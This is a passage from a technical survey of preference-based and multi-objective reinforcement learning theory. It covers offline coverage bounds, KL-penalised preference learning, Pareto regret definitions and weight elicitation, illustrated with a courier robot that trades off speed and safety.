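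Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the N comparisons, where x is the feature difference in each comparison, and r is the radius of the ellipsoid. Comparisons measure only differences, so the vector v serves as a fixed reference point that lets the agent measure how much better a policy is than something in the data. Coverage is measured by c(π), which is small when many comparisons lie in the direction in which π differs from v.

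For the courier, take v to be the features of fast, which appears in every comparison.

| Policy | Difference from fast (speed, safety, red lights) | Coverage number c |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (−3, 5, 0) | 1.4 |
| Careful | (−8, 8, 0) | 1.4 |
| Poor | (−5, 3, 0) | 2.0 |
| Reckless | (4, 0, 1) | unbounded as λ approaches 0 |

Poor appears in no comparison, but the data still cover it because utility is linear, so the agent can apply what it learned from other runs. For reckless, the worst case includes the heaviest penalty that the limits on the weights allow. If that penalty is 10 points per red light, reckless has a pessimistic score of about 2 − 10 = −8 relative to fast. Fast scores 0 and balanced scores 1 minus a margin for noise, so with enough labels the agent picks balanced.

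If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the chosen policy's true score is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of the best policy, π*. The pessimistic score of π* is at most 2·r·c(π*) below its true score, so the chosen policy's true score is also at most that far below the true score of π*, however uncertain the other policies are. The same argument works for any target policy in place of π*, so the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well, even if the best policy isn't one of them.

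Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true weights if its radius is

r = constant · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/N + λW²)

where W bounds the length of the weight vector. If Σ is invertible, λ can be zero. If the target policy runs red lights and the data contain none, the bound never falls below a constant times W, however large N is.

When Σ is invertible and c is computed from each compared pair's own feature difference, the average of c² over the pairs is exactly d. A target with c² = d is therefore about as well covered as a typical pair in the data. With 10 features, δ = 0.05, κ = 9.5 and an allowed error of 0.1, such a target needs about 1.2 million comparisons, times the square of an unspecified constant. A target with c ten times as large needs a hundred times as many. Choosing v = 0 would raise the coverage number of balanced from 1.4 to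 11.1, and the guarantee would then require about 60 times as much data.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that any method must lose at least a constant times c√(d/N) in some problem, so the upper bound's dependence on coverage, features and sample size is the best possible. The lower bound has no factor of kappa. Kappa in the upper bound should be evaluated at a score difference of 2BW, twice the value in the printed theorem, because scores range from −BW to BW if B bounds the length of the feature vectors.

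Many datasets for language models contain rankings, which developers split into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this practice too, but its sample size N counts rankings, so a ranking of five answers is one sample even though it produces ten pairs. Fitting the full ranking directly is more accurate in the limit of large N. However, its finite-sample bound requires K⁴ times as many rankings to guarantee the same error, where K is the number of answers in each ranking. For five answers, that is 625 times as many. Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose proof.

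### When a penalty can replace pessimism

Computing the worst case is straightforward for a linear reward but often impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty commonly used for language models can serve instead, by keeping the policy within what the data covers.

Wu and colleagues show that with this penalty an offline agent can use the fitted reward directly. For rewards between 0 and 1 and M candidate reward functions, the Bradley-Terry version of their theorem requires

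N ≥ 6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(M/δ)/ε

comparisons, where a small η means a heavy penalty. C is the largest ratio between the probability that the reference produces a given pair of responses and the probability of that pair in the data. It is 1 if both responses came from the reference. Because N grows as 1/ε, halving the error only doubles the data. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 10^14 at η = 10.

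The penalty also prevents the red-light failure. The learned policy's probability for each response stays within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's, so a response that the reference never gives keeps a probability of zero. However, like Wu and colleagues' online result, this result covers single-step problems and measures error on the penalised objective.

### Covering whole trajectories or single steps

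For trajectory comparisons, Zhu and colleagues state the same rate in N and d, with features summed over the steps. When the reward isn't linear in known features, theorists usually measure coverage by comparing how often the target policy and the data policy produce the same behaviour. There are two common versions:

- Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data.
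- State-action coverage is the largest such ratio for taking a particular action in a particular state at a particular step.

Suppose there is one state per step, the data policy picks uniformly at random among four actions, and the target policy always takes one particular action. The state-action ratio is then 4, while the trajectory ratio over 20 steps is 4^20, or about a trillion. The state-action ratio is never larger than the trajectory ratio, so requiring it to be small is the weaker condition. The state-action ratio can still be very large if reaching an important state takes a long series of actions that the data policy rarely takes.

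Earlier analyses of offline preference learning, a literature that includes Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), often rely on trajectory coverage. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that state-action coverage is enough when the score is a sum of per-step rewards.

Let g be the error in a trajectory's estimated total reward. The labels make the variance of g small over the data, but the agent needs the average of g to be about the same for the target policy as for the data policy. The squared gap between those averages is at most the variance times the trajectory ratio. Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality that replaces the trajectory ratio with H times the state-action ratio, which reduces the factor in the example from a trillion to 80.

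The sharper inequality assumes that the data policy chooses actions based only on the current state. Among runs that pass through a given state, the parts before and after it are then independent, so their errors can't systematically cancel. The total can therefore be accurate across the data only if each part is accurate, apart from offsets that don't affect the ranking of policies.

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two steps. First, it looks for a reward function and a value function (which estimates future reward) that fit the labels, are consistent with each other and make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the data. Then it shifts the policy towards actions to which this pessimistic value function assigns high values. At the end, it picks a policy at random from these rounds and uses it for a whole episode.

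The theorem assumes that the trajectories are independent draws from one data policy and that the true reward is among the candidates. The set of value functions must also be rich enough to represent the result of a one-step update for every candidate reward and policy. This last condition, called completeness, is hard to satisfy because any function added to the set brings new updates that the set must also contain.

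If each trajectory comes with a noisy numerical score, about H⁴·C/ε² trajectories suffice, where C is now the state-action ratio. For 20 steps, C = 4 and an allowed error of 1 out of 20, that is 640,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ren and Xie also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in some problem with C at most 2. An earlier lower bound for agents that see the reward at every step is H³/ε². The hard problem for trajectory scores has one state per step and two actions, so its difficulty doesn't come from exploration or unknown transitions. However, its labels are extremely noisy because each score is either 0 or H, whatever the actual return. With more precise scores, far fewer trajectories could be enough.

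Ren and Xie describe the rate for comparisons as the same up to constants that depend on the choice model, but those constants can be enormous. The leading term multiplies the number of samples by 1 + 2κ/γ², where γ is how strongly the person's choices respond to score differences and κ is evaluated at a difference of γH.

| Sensitivity γ | Chance of preferring a run that is 1 point better | Factor for 20 steps | Pairs for an error of 1 |
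|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53% | about 1,800 | about 1.2 billion |
| 1 | 73% | about 970 million | about 6 × 10^14 |

The value 0.12 is roughly the best case for 20 steps, because labels are close to coin tosses when people are less sensitive and nearly certain for large differences when they are more sensitive. The result therefore removes the exponential factor from covering whole trajectories, but another remains from the choice model. The lower bound for scores doesn't show whether this remaining factor is avoidable, and Ren and Xie prove no matching bound for comparisons.

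State-action coverage is not enough for every goal. Suppose a run is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie construct environments with deterministic transitions and C at most 2 in which any offline learner needs at least 2^(H−2) labelled runs to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. For 20 steps, that is about 260,000 runs. The learner needs this many because almost every run in the data fails, and a failed run gives almost no information about which steps were wrong. Using comparisons instead of labels doesn't avoid this requirement, because the labels of two runs are enough to simulate a comparison between them.

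### Checking coverage in a real dataset

Under linear utility, anyone with the dataset can compute Σ. If it has an eigenvalue near zero, the comparisons barely test some combination of features, such as red lights in the courier's data. Anyone with the dataset can also compute the coverage number of any policy whose average features they can estimate. Estimating those features requires only sampled responses for a language model, but test runs or a model of the environment for a robot. Since the guarantee holds for any target policy, a practitioner can check one that would be good enough without knowing which is best.

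Probability ratios are harder to check because they depend on rare events. If 1,000 recorded trips contain no red-light violations, the data policy's true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a target policy that runs a red light on 30% of trips, the ratio is then at least 100 and may be infinite. No finite dataset can establish the largest ratio over all states and actions in a large environment without further assumptions.

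The data also can't show whether they cover the best policy, because which policy is best depends on the reward the agent is trying to learn. They can't rule out a missing feature either. If the designers had never recorded red lights, no eigenvalue of Σ would reveal the omission, and the coverage number of reckless would be finite. The theorems also assume that all the labels reflect one stable goal, which may be false even when coverage is good.

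### Starting online learning from old comparisons

Collecting new comparisons can fill gaps in the offline data, which pessimism only avoids. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) starts online learning from offline comparisons and models how competent each rater is. Its warmPref-PS algorithm does this for linear bandits. Its PSPL algorithm compares trajectories and samples plausible rewards and transition probabilities, much like Dueling Posterior Sampling.

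Modelling rater competence matters because some labels are more informative than others. On a close pair, a rater whose choices respond half as strongly to score differences as another's provides about a quarter as much information per label. Treating all raters alike would give the less informative labels too much influence.

Agnihotri bounds PSPL's Bayesian simple regret, the final policy's shortfall averaged over a prior distribution on possible environments and rewards. This guarantee is weaker than the pessimistic bounds, which hold for every reward that satisfies their assumptions. A person whose weights are unlikely under the prior may have much higher regret than the average.

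The prior also determines whether the robot runs the first red light. Offline comparisons without violations leave the posterior over the penalty close to the prior. If the prior allows a small penalty, a sampled reward may sometimes favour reckless driving, and the robot will then learn about the penalty by running a red light.

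## Measuring regret when there are several objectives

The bounds so far compare the agent with the best policy for one hidden score. With several objectives and no agreed weights, there may be no single best policy, so regret is undefined until someone chooses a benchmark. This choice can matter more than how fast regret grows. For example, one theorem with regret of order √T may guarantee that every customer gets nearly the best service for their own weights, while a robot that ignores safety completely can still meet the bound in another theorem of the same order.

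In the work discussed here, the agent either sees a numerical return for every objective or knows the rewards in advance. Nobody compares trajectories, so these bounds include no label count and no factor of kappa.

### Scoring the courier in different ways

Suppose the robot runs the same policy in every episode. Its regret per episode depends on the benchmark:

| Policy (speed, safety) | Pareto gap | Loss, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Loss, weights (0.9, 0.1) | Largest loss over all weights |
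|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Balanced (7, 7) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Careful (2, 10) | 0 | 1 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Poor (5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 |

The two middle columns show scalarized regret, the shortfall from the best score for a given set of weights. A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) scores fast at 9.2 and careful at 2.8, so they lose 6.4 per episode under careful. If users announce different weights in different episodes, each episode's loss uses the weights announced for it. A low total then means that, on average, users got close to the best service for the trade-off they asked for.

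The last column shows each policy's worst-case loss over all weights. The loss is always largest when all the weight is on one objective, so this figure is the policy's largest shortfall from the best achievable value of any single objective. A low figure means that the policy serves no user badly. Often no single policy can achieve this, and in this example even the balanced policy leaves some user 3 points short of the best value achievable for them.

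A fourth criterion is the error in covering the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that Pareto optimal policies achieve. The agent learns many policies and gives each user the one that best suits their weights. The error is the most that any user then loses compared with the best possible policy for their weights. A robot that has learned the fast, balanced and careful policies has an error of zero, because whatever the user's weights, one of the three is best.

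The Pareto gap ranks the policies very differently. Only "poor" has a positive gap, yet the user with weights (0.9, 0.1) is better off with "poor" than with "careful".

### How Pareto regret is defined

A policy's Pareto gap is the smallest amount that, when added to all its returns, leaves no policy better on every objective. If J_i(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i, then

gap(π) = max over policies π′ of min over objectives i of [ J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ]

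The gap is never negative because π′ can be π itself. The balanced policy scores 2 higher than the poor policy on both objectives, so the poor policy's gap is 2. The careful policy's gap is 0 because no policy is safer.

Drugan and Nowe (2013) introduced the idea in *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*. They add the same amount to every return until the result is incomparable with every Pareto optimal vector, meaning better on one objective and worse on another. This definition, taken literally, gives no gap for poor, because (5 + ε, 5 + ε) is never better than (7, 7) on one objective and worse on the other. Guan and Xu (2026), in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, identify several such cases and fix them with a max-min formula like the one above.

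*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the gap as a weighted difference in returns, with the weights chosen to make the difference as small as possible. If policies can be randomized, the minimax theorem implies that the Pareto gap is the smallest loss over all possible weights. It is therefore the loss of the user who loses least, whereas the last column of the table shows the loss of the user who loses most. Every user loses at least 2 under the poor policy, but a user who cares only about safety loses nothing under the careful policy, so the careful policy's Pareto gap is zero.

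There are two ways to extend the gap to T rounds. Drugan and Nowe add up the gaps of the options played. *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit* (Xu and Klabjan, 2022) instead compares the agent's total returns with the totals that each fixed option would have earned. This second version also works when an adversary changes the rewards every round. The two versions can give very different values. A robot that alternates between fast and careful has zero regret under the first version, since both options have a gap of 0. Its regret under the second version is T, because it averages (6, 6) per round and balanced would have earned 1 more per round on both objectives.

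### Why low Pareto regret is easy to achieve

Xu and Klabjan prove that Pareto regret is never larger than the ordinary regret on any one objective. This follows from the formula, because the minimum over objectives is at most the difference on speed, which is at most the agent's shortfall from the best speed. The agent can therefore pick one objective before the first round, run a standard bandit algorithm on it and ignore the others. Xu and Klabjan use this method to obtain Pareto regret of order log T when each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and of order √T when an adversary chooses them. They also prove lower bounds of the same orders. For the adversarial case, they make all the objectives identical, which reduces the problem to an ordinary bandit.

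A robot that always maximises speed therefore has zero Pareto regret, however unsafe it is. If policies tie for the highest speed, it may not even be Pareto optimal. Suppose a fifth policy has speed 10 and safety 0. Its gap is 0 because no policy is faster, even though fast has the same speed and is safer. Qiu and colleagues prove that a gap of zero means only that the policy is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is strictly better on every objective.

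*Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Davoodi and Maghsudi, 2025) gives a more extreme example with three arms that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). An agent that always plays the third arm earns nothing but has zero Pareto regret, because each of the other arms ties with the third arm on one objective. If the benchmark includes mixtures, the third arm's gap rises to 1/2, because alternating between the first two arms earns an average of (1/2, 1/2).

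Adding an irrelevant objective has a similar effect. Guan and Xu show that if all arms always earn the same reward on one objective, every agent has zero Pareto regret. If the courier's designers added battery use as an objective and all four policies used the same amount, the gap for the policy poor would fall from 2 to 0.

Drugan and Nowe's algorithm, Pareto UCB1, keeps an optimistic estimate of every arm's reward vector and picks at random among the arms that no other arm dominates under these estimates. If P arms are Pareto optimal, each dominated arm adds at most

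8 log(T · (mP)^(1/4)) / gap

to the regret bound, plus a small constant. For the courier, with returns divided by 10 to fit the theorem's range, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 390. An agent that always ran poor would have a regret of 2,000. Below about 1,600 rounds, the bound is larger than the regret from always running poor, so it has no content.

The leading term of a newer bound doesn't depend on the number of objectives. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (Guan and Xu, 2026) proves regret of order K log T / g for K arms, where g is the margin between the best and second-best arms on the objective where that margin is largest. If the margins on two objectives are 0.001 and 1, the bound scales with 1 instead of 1,000. The algorithm compares arms on each objective until one arm is clearly the best on some objective, then plays that arm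 in every remaining round. This arm is Pareto optimal under the paper's assumption that ties like the one above don't occur.

For the courier, the algorithm would settle on fast or careful, but never on balanced, which comes second on both objectives but is best for anyone who weights them roughly equally. In the paper's tests on Spotify data, the algorithm's Pareto regret was at least 111 times lower than the baselines'. In some of the paper's tests, however, the algorithm did worse on an empirical measure of fairness.

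For adversarial rewards between 0 and 1, the other paper by Guan and Xu finds the best possible regret rate. With at least four arms and at least two objectives, it is of order min{U, √(KU)}, where U is the largest total reward that any arm earns on any objective. This rate doesn't depend on the number of objectives, but the agent can achieve it by optimising just one, so low regret doesn't mean that the agent has balanced them all.

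Davoodi and Maghsudi propose a stricter criterion. Their agent selects a set of arms in each round, and for every Pareto optimal arm, some selection must keep up with it on all objectives at once. An agent that only plays fast fails this test because it falls 8 points per round behind careful on safety. The rate is also slower, at T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). With four arms and a million rounds, this is about 38,000, compared with 2,000 for √(KT), ignoring constants. The algorithm also needs several runs per round, which may not be possible with a single courier robot.

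These results are for bandits. A task with states can be treated as a bandit with one arm per policy, but even small tasks have far too many policies for a bound that grows with the number of arms K to be useful. The single-objective argument still applies to tasks with states, because an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises speed has Pareto regret no larger than its speed regret.

### When weighted sums reach the whole front

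To serve every user, the agent needs to find all the Pareto optimal policies. An obvious method is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives and vary the weights. Whether this works depends on whether policies can be randomised.

If the robot tosses a fair coin before each episode and runs fast on heads and careful on tails, its expected return is (6, 6). Biased coins give the other points on the line between (10, 2) and (2, 10). The expected returns of randomized policies therefore form a convex set, and Qiu and colleagues show that this set is a polytope, with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Each Pareto optimal point lies on a face or corner where some weighted sum with positive weights is largest, so varying the positive weights finds every Pareto optimal policy and no others. If some weights can be zero, varying them also finds policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal,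 such as the one with speed 10 and safety 0.

The coin-tossing robot earns (6, 6) only on average, since each run earns either (10, 2) or (2, 10). A customer who needs at least 5 on both objectives in every delivery would never be satisfied, even though the average meets that requirement. Linear utility does not capture this problem, because a weighted sum gives a certain (6, 6) and the coin toss the same expected score.

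If policies must be deterministic, weighted sums can miss parts of the front. Suppose poor is unavailable and balanced earns (5.5, 5.5) instead of (7, 7). Neither fast nor careful dominates it, so it is Pareto optimal. But it scores 5.5 for any weights that sum to one, while the better of fast and careful always scores at least 6. Drugan and Nowe give an example with four Pareto optimal arms, but weighted sums can find only two of them.

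### When Chebyshev scalarization is still needed

Chebyshev scalarization evaluates a policy by its largest weighted shortfall:

loss(π) = max over objectives i of λ_i · (best possible J_i − J_i(π))

Qiu and colleagues add a tiny constant to each shortfall. In the modified example, the best possible return on each objective is 10, so with equal weights the fast and careful policies each have a loss of 4, while the balanced policy has a loss of 2.25. Minimising this loss therefore finds the policy that weighted sums miss. With suitable weights, minimising it can find every Pareto optimal policy, even if only deterministic policies are allowed.

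It also helps with randomized policies when the front has flat stretches. In the original example, a user might want a half-and-half mix of fast and balanced, which earns (8.5, 4.5). Weighted sums rank balanced higher when the speed weight is just below 5/8 and fast higher when it is just above. At exactly 5/8, every mix of the two scores the same, so the optimiser could return any of them. Chebyshev weights of about (0.79, 0.21) select the half-and-half mix, because its shortfalls of 1.5 and 5.5 are equal after weighting.

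However, these weights do not mean the same thing as weights in a sum. A person with linear utility and weights of (0.79, 0.21) would prefer fast, and would lose about 0.64 per episode under the mix that the Chebyshev method selects. A theorem that bounds Chebyshev loss therefore doesn't bound scalarized regret with the same weights.

If several policies tie for the smallest Chebyshev loss, some may be only weakly Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a smooth version of the loss that makes it easier to tell these policies from the others. Their online algorithm needs about 1/ε² episodes to bring the Chebyshev loss within ε of its minimum for one set of weights, ignoring factors that depend on the environment. Their algorithms use randomized policies, so they leave open the deterministic case, where weighted sums can miss part of the front.

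### Weights that change but are announced

Consider a robot whose customers each state their weights before a trip. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, allow an adversary to choose the weights w_t in every episode, as long as the agent learns them before it acts. Regret is then

Regret(T) = sum over episodes of [ best score under w_t − score of the agent's policy under w_t ]

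The benchmark can use a different policy in every episode, so a fixed policy generally cannot match it. If the weights alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the best fixed policy is a balanced one, which loses 2.2 per episode relative to the benchmark, or 22,000 over 10,000 episodes.

An agent that adapts can still achieve regret of order √T because the environment doesn't change. Every trip gives information about traffic and pedestrians, whatever the customer wanted. As in section 2, the agent estimates the transitions from experience and adds a bonus for what it has rarely tried. When new weights arrive, it finds the policy that looks best under these optimistic estimates. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the agent doesn't underestimate the best achievable score for any weights. Its regret is therefore limited by the sum of the bonuses, each of which shrinks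 as the agent collects more data.

For S states, A actions and H steps, the bound is

Regret(T) ≤ Õ(√(min(m, S) · H² · S · A · T))

once T is large enough, and a lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound is about 400√T for one objective and 566√T for two, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average loss then falls to 1, out of a maximum return of 20, after about 160,000 and 320,000 episodes, respectively. Because of the minimum in the formula, going beyond 100 objectives would not increase the bound further.

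This guarantee is much stronger than a bound on Pareto regret because it covers the trade-off each customer requested. But the customer has to state numerical weights, and the agent has to know the reward for every objective in advance, so only the transitions are unknown. If the weights changed without an announcement, the agent would also have to detect the change.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studies how much conflict between objectives adds to the regret. Suppose the weights cycle through (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), so the robot needs a fast, a balanced and a careful policy in turn. The conflict coefficient Γ measures how much the state-action pairs each policy visits differ from the average over all three. It ranges from 0, when the policies behave identically, to the number of policies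 minus one (2 here), when no two policies ever take the same action in the same state at the same step.

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H√((1 + Γ)T), so maximum conflict between three policies raises the bound by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Their upper bound has the same form, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how hard the environment is to explore.

The upper bound depends on two strong assumptions. First, for any weights, the best policy must visit states and actions with the same frequencies as some mixture of a few basis policies. Second, every policy that the agent runs must also be such a mixture, which a learner can't ensure before it knows the basis policies. For example, a courier that tried the "poor" policy even once would violate the second assumption, since no mixture of the other three policies earns (5, 5). The first assumption held only approximately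 in the paper's test on a simulated hopping robot, where the measured error fell from 0.443 with 3 basis policies to 0.231 with 15.

### Exploring before anyone has named their weights

A developer may have to train the robot before meeting any customers. Wu, Braverman and Yang also analyse this case, which they call preference-free exploration ("preference" here means weights). The agent first explores without any weights. It must then be able to compute a policy within ε of the best for whatever weights someone names, without further exploration. This is a guarantee about covering the front, and about

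min(m, S) · H³ · S · A / ε²

trajectories are enough. In the example with two objectives and an allowed error of 1, that is 6.4 million trajectories, twice the figure for learning one fixed reward in section 1. Once the agent has collected them, it can serve any number of customers. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of H, which leaves a gap between 320,000 and 6.4 million.

In this setting too, the agent knows the reward vectors. Qiu and colleagues drop that requirement, and their algorithm estimates the rewards from noisy observations during exploration. The number of exploration rounds again grows as 1/ε², but their guarantee is for Chebyshev loss.

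Developers can train a single language model that receives the objective weights in its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the choice of training weights strongly affects the results. Sampling mostly near-equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs. Their method, MAESTRO, uses an adversary to shift training towards the weights for which the current model scores lowest. It produced the best Pareto front on most of their tasks.

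However, the lowest score is not the same as the largest regret. A courier that already had the best policy for every user would score 7 for equal weights and 10 for a user who cares only about speed. An adversary that looked for low scores would keep training on equal weights, even though the courier could not improve on them. Lee and colleagues prove that a model within ε of the best for every set of weights is approximately Pareto optimal when all the weights are positive. But this result assumes coverage of the front and does not give a number of samples sufficient to achieve it.

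## Learning trade-offs from overall or objective-by-objective judgments

When the agent receives only comparisons, what it can learn about a trade-off depends on the question the person answers. Suppose a person compares courier runs with logistic noise and is equally sensitive to score differences on every question. The table gives the chance that they choose the first run:

| Runs compared | Which was faster? | Which was safer? | Which was better overall? (own weights 0.5, 0.5) | Which was better if speed counts 0.8 and safety 0.2? |
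|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and careful | 99.97% | 0.03% | 50% | 99% |
| Balanced and fast | 5% | 99% | 73% | 20% |
| Balanced and balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the overall question, the model predicts 50% in both the top and bottom rows. Choosing the fast run over the careful one gains 8 points of speed and loses 8 points of safety, while choosing between two balanced runs changes neither score. Overall labels therefore can't distinguish conflict between objectives from indifference.

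Overall labels from one person also can't reveal the separate returns, only their weighted sum. For a person with equal weights, returns of (10, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 10) all score 6, so the person's labels fit all three equally well.

### One label for each objective

Asking separately which run was faster and which was safer creates m separate Bradley-Terry problems. Each works like the single-reward problem in section 3, where an ellipsoid contains the true parameters with probability 1 − δ. To make all m estimates accurate at once, the agent can allow each ellipsoid a failure probability of δ/m. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ, even if their errors are related. The total is

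labels = constant · m · κ² · c² · (d + log(m/δ)) / ε²

where c is the coverage number and ε is the allowed error in each return, measured relative to a reference policy. In section 3's example with 10 features and an allowed error of 0.1, one objective needs about 1.2 million labels, ignoring the constant. Two objectives need 2.5 million and ten need 14 million. Almost all of the increase comes from the factor m. The number of runs hardly rises, because the person can answer all m questions about the same pair.

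If every objective's estimated return is accurate to within ε, so is every weighted sum whose weights add up to one. For any user's weights, the agent can therefore pick the policy with the highest estimated weighted return among those the data cover and lose at most 2ε relative to the best of them. Fitting a separate reward to each user's overall labels would take about as many labels per user as one objective does, so collecting labels by objective takes fewer in total once there are more users than objectives.

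However, separate labels don't determine the exchange rate between objectives, because each fitted return is measured in units of the noise in its own labels. Suppose people are half as sensitive to differences in safety as to differences in speed. The fitted safety returns are then half as large, and at equal weights the fast policy scores 5.5 and the balanced policy 5.25. The agent picks the fast policy, although the balanced one is actually better by one point. The set of Pareto optimal policies stays the same, but the agent matches users to the wrong policies.

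The method also assumes that people can judge safety while ignoring speed. Suppose each point of speed makes a run seem a quarter of a point safer. A user with weights (0.3, 0.7) should get the careful policy, which scores 7.6, but the agent gives them the balanced one, which scores 7. More labels would not correct this. A designer can detect this bias by asking which run was safer for pairs that are equally safe but differ in speed. The answers would split evenly if speed had no influence, but in this example people would call the faster run safer 88% of the time when the speeds differ by 8.

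### Labels for stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose Pb-MORL, in which a teacher compares two runs under weights that the agent specifies, as in the last column of the table. Because the weights vary between questions, the labels can reveal each return separately. They can also determine the exchange rate, provided the teacher is equally sensitive at all weights.

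Their main theorem states that a procedure finds the entire convex Pareto front, meaning every policy that is best for some weighted sum of the objectives. The procedure goes through a grid of weights and, for each setting, keeps every policy that no other policy beats. The theorem requires a teacher who answers without error for any pair of runs and any weights, and it doesn't give the number of comparisons needed.

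Two of the assumptions concern the teacher's judgments:

- Consistency means that the teacher gives the same label whenever they see the same two behaviours under the same weights. Old labels therefore stay valid, which rules out a goal that changes over time.
- Transitivity means that a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It rules out cycles, in which every policy loses to another and the procedure would keep none of them.

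These conditions guarantee a ranking for each set of weights, but they don't guarantee that the ranking comes from a weighted sum. For example, a teacher who judges every run by the lower of its two returns is consistent and transitive. If balanced earned (5.5, 5.5), this teacher would prefer it to both fast and careful, which no weighted sum does. Mu and colleagues must therefore separately assume that a true reward vector exists, and much of the theorem depends on this assumption.

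Another assumption is too strong as written, because it requires the best policy for any weights to remain best for all slightly different weights. This fails in any task where the best policy depends on the weights, including the courier's, where the best policy switches between balanced and fast at a speed weight of 5/8. The proof still works if the grid includes at least one suitable setting of the weights for every policy on the convex front. For the courier's three policies on that front, a grid spacing of less than 1/4 is enough.

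The procedure also compares individual runs, so it can rank policies wrongly when their returns depend on luck. Longer runs don't solve this, because Mu and colleagues discount later rewards and early luck therefore has a lasting effect.

A further theorem covers Pareto fronts where maximizing weighted sums finds only some of the policies. Its procedure puts all the weight on one objective at a time, so each label compares two policies on a single objective. It discards a policy only if another is better on every objective. The courier's four policies require 12 error-free labels, two for each of the six pairs. The number of labels grows with the square of the number of policies, so the procedure is impractical for most tasks with states. It also keeps some policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

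Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that calculated each weighted sum from the true rewards, so their experiments didn't test whether people can judge runs by weights that aren't their own. On an energy-management task and a driving task, the method outperformed an agent trained on the true rewards. Since no reward model can be more accurate than the true rewards, this suggests that the agent trained on them had not found the best policies.

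### Finding one person's hidden weights

In the third approach, the person says only which option they prefer overall, and the agent infers their weights. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues that people find comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and that comparisons are typically more stable over time.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) shows that very few comparisons can be enough if the agent already knows the transitions and the reward for every objective. The person compares whole policies without random error, but answers "indistinguishable" when their scores differ by ε or less. This ε describes the person's precision rather than the allowed loss, and "indistinguishable" means that the scores are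 close, not that the policies are incomparable.

Suppose the courier's user has weights of (0.6, 0.4) and can't distinguish scores that differ by 0.2 or less. Assume also that a parked robot earns zero on both objectives. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the best policy for each objective, here fast and careful, and asks which the user prefers. Fast scores 6.8 and careful 5.2, so fast becomes the benchmark.
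2. It looks for policies whose returns point in different directions from the benchmark's. With two objectives it needs only one, and careful qualifies.
3. It mixes the benchmark with staying parked and adjusts the mix by binary search until the user can't distinguish it from careful. Running fast on half of all trips scores 3.4, which is too low. Running it on three quarters scores 5.1, which is close enough.
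4. It concludes that careful is worth about 0.75 times as much as fast and solves the resulting equation, which gives a speed weight of 0.61.

The agent then correctly picks "balanced", after six comparisons in total. Two early comparisons test whether "careful" could be worth several times as much as "fast".

In general, the method needs about m·log(m/ε) comparisons. The simplest version's loss bound is proportional to (√m + 1)^(m + 14/3) · ε^(1/3) when the policies' returns span all m directions. A refined version replaces the first factor with m^(13/6), which reduces it from about 85,000 to 33 for five objectives. The refinement requires a threshold based on ε, which the agent can estimate by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of it.

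The limiting factor is the user's precision rather than the number of questions. The loss bound scales with the cube root of the smallest difference the user can notice, so making the bound ten times smaller would require the user to notice differences 1,000 times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether this is the best possible rate.

The low count also depends on error-free answers. With logistic noise, the user chooses almost at random as the search approaches the point of indifference. Estimating a score gap near zero with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 400 labels (section 2), and a standard error of 0.01 takes 40,000.

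The theorem also requires the parked robot to earn zero on both objectives. The robot delivers nothing, but it is probably very safe, so its safety return may not be zero. Since the agent knows the returns, it could still write an equation for the weights, but the stated bound would no longer apply directly.

To make policies easier to compare, Shao and colleagues represent each one by at most m + 1 possible runs, with probabilities chosen so that their average return exactly equals the policy's. In their example, a traveller compares a drive that takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise with a subway trip that always takes an hour. This avoids the problem from section 1 that single runs can misrepresent a policy, but the user now has to weigh probabilities correctly.

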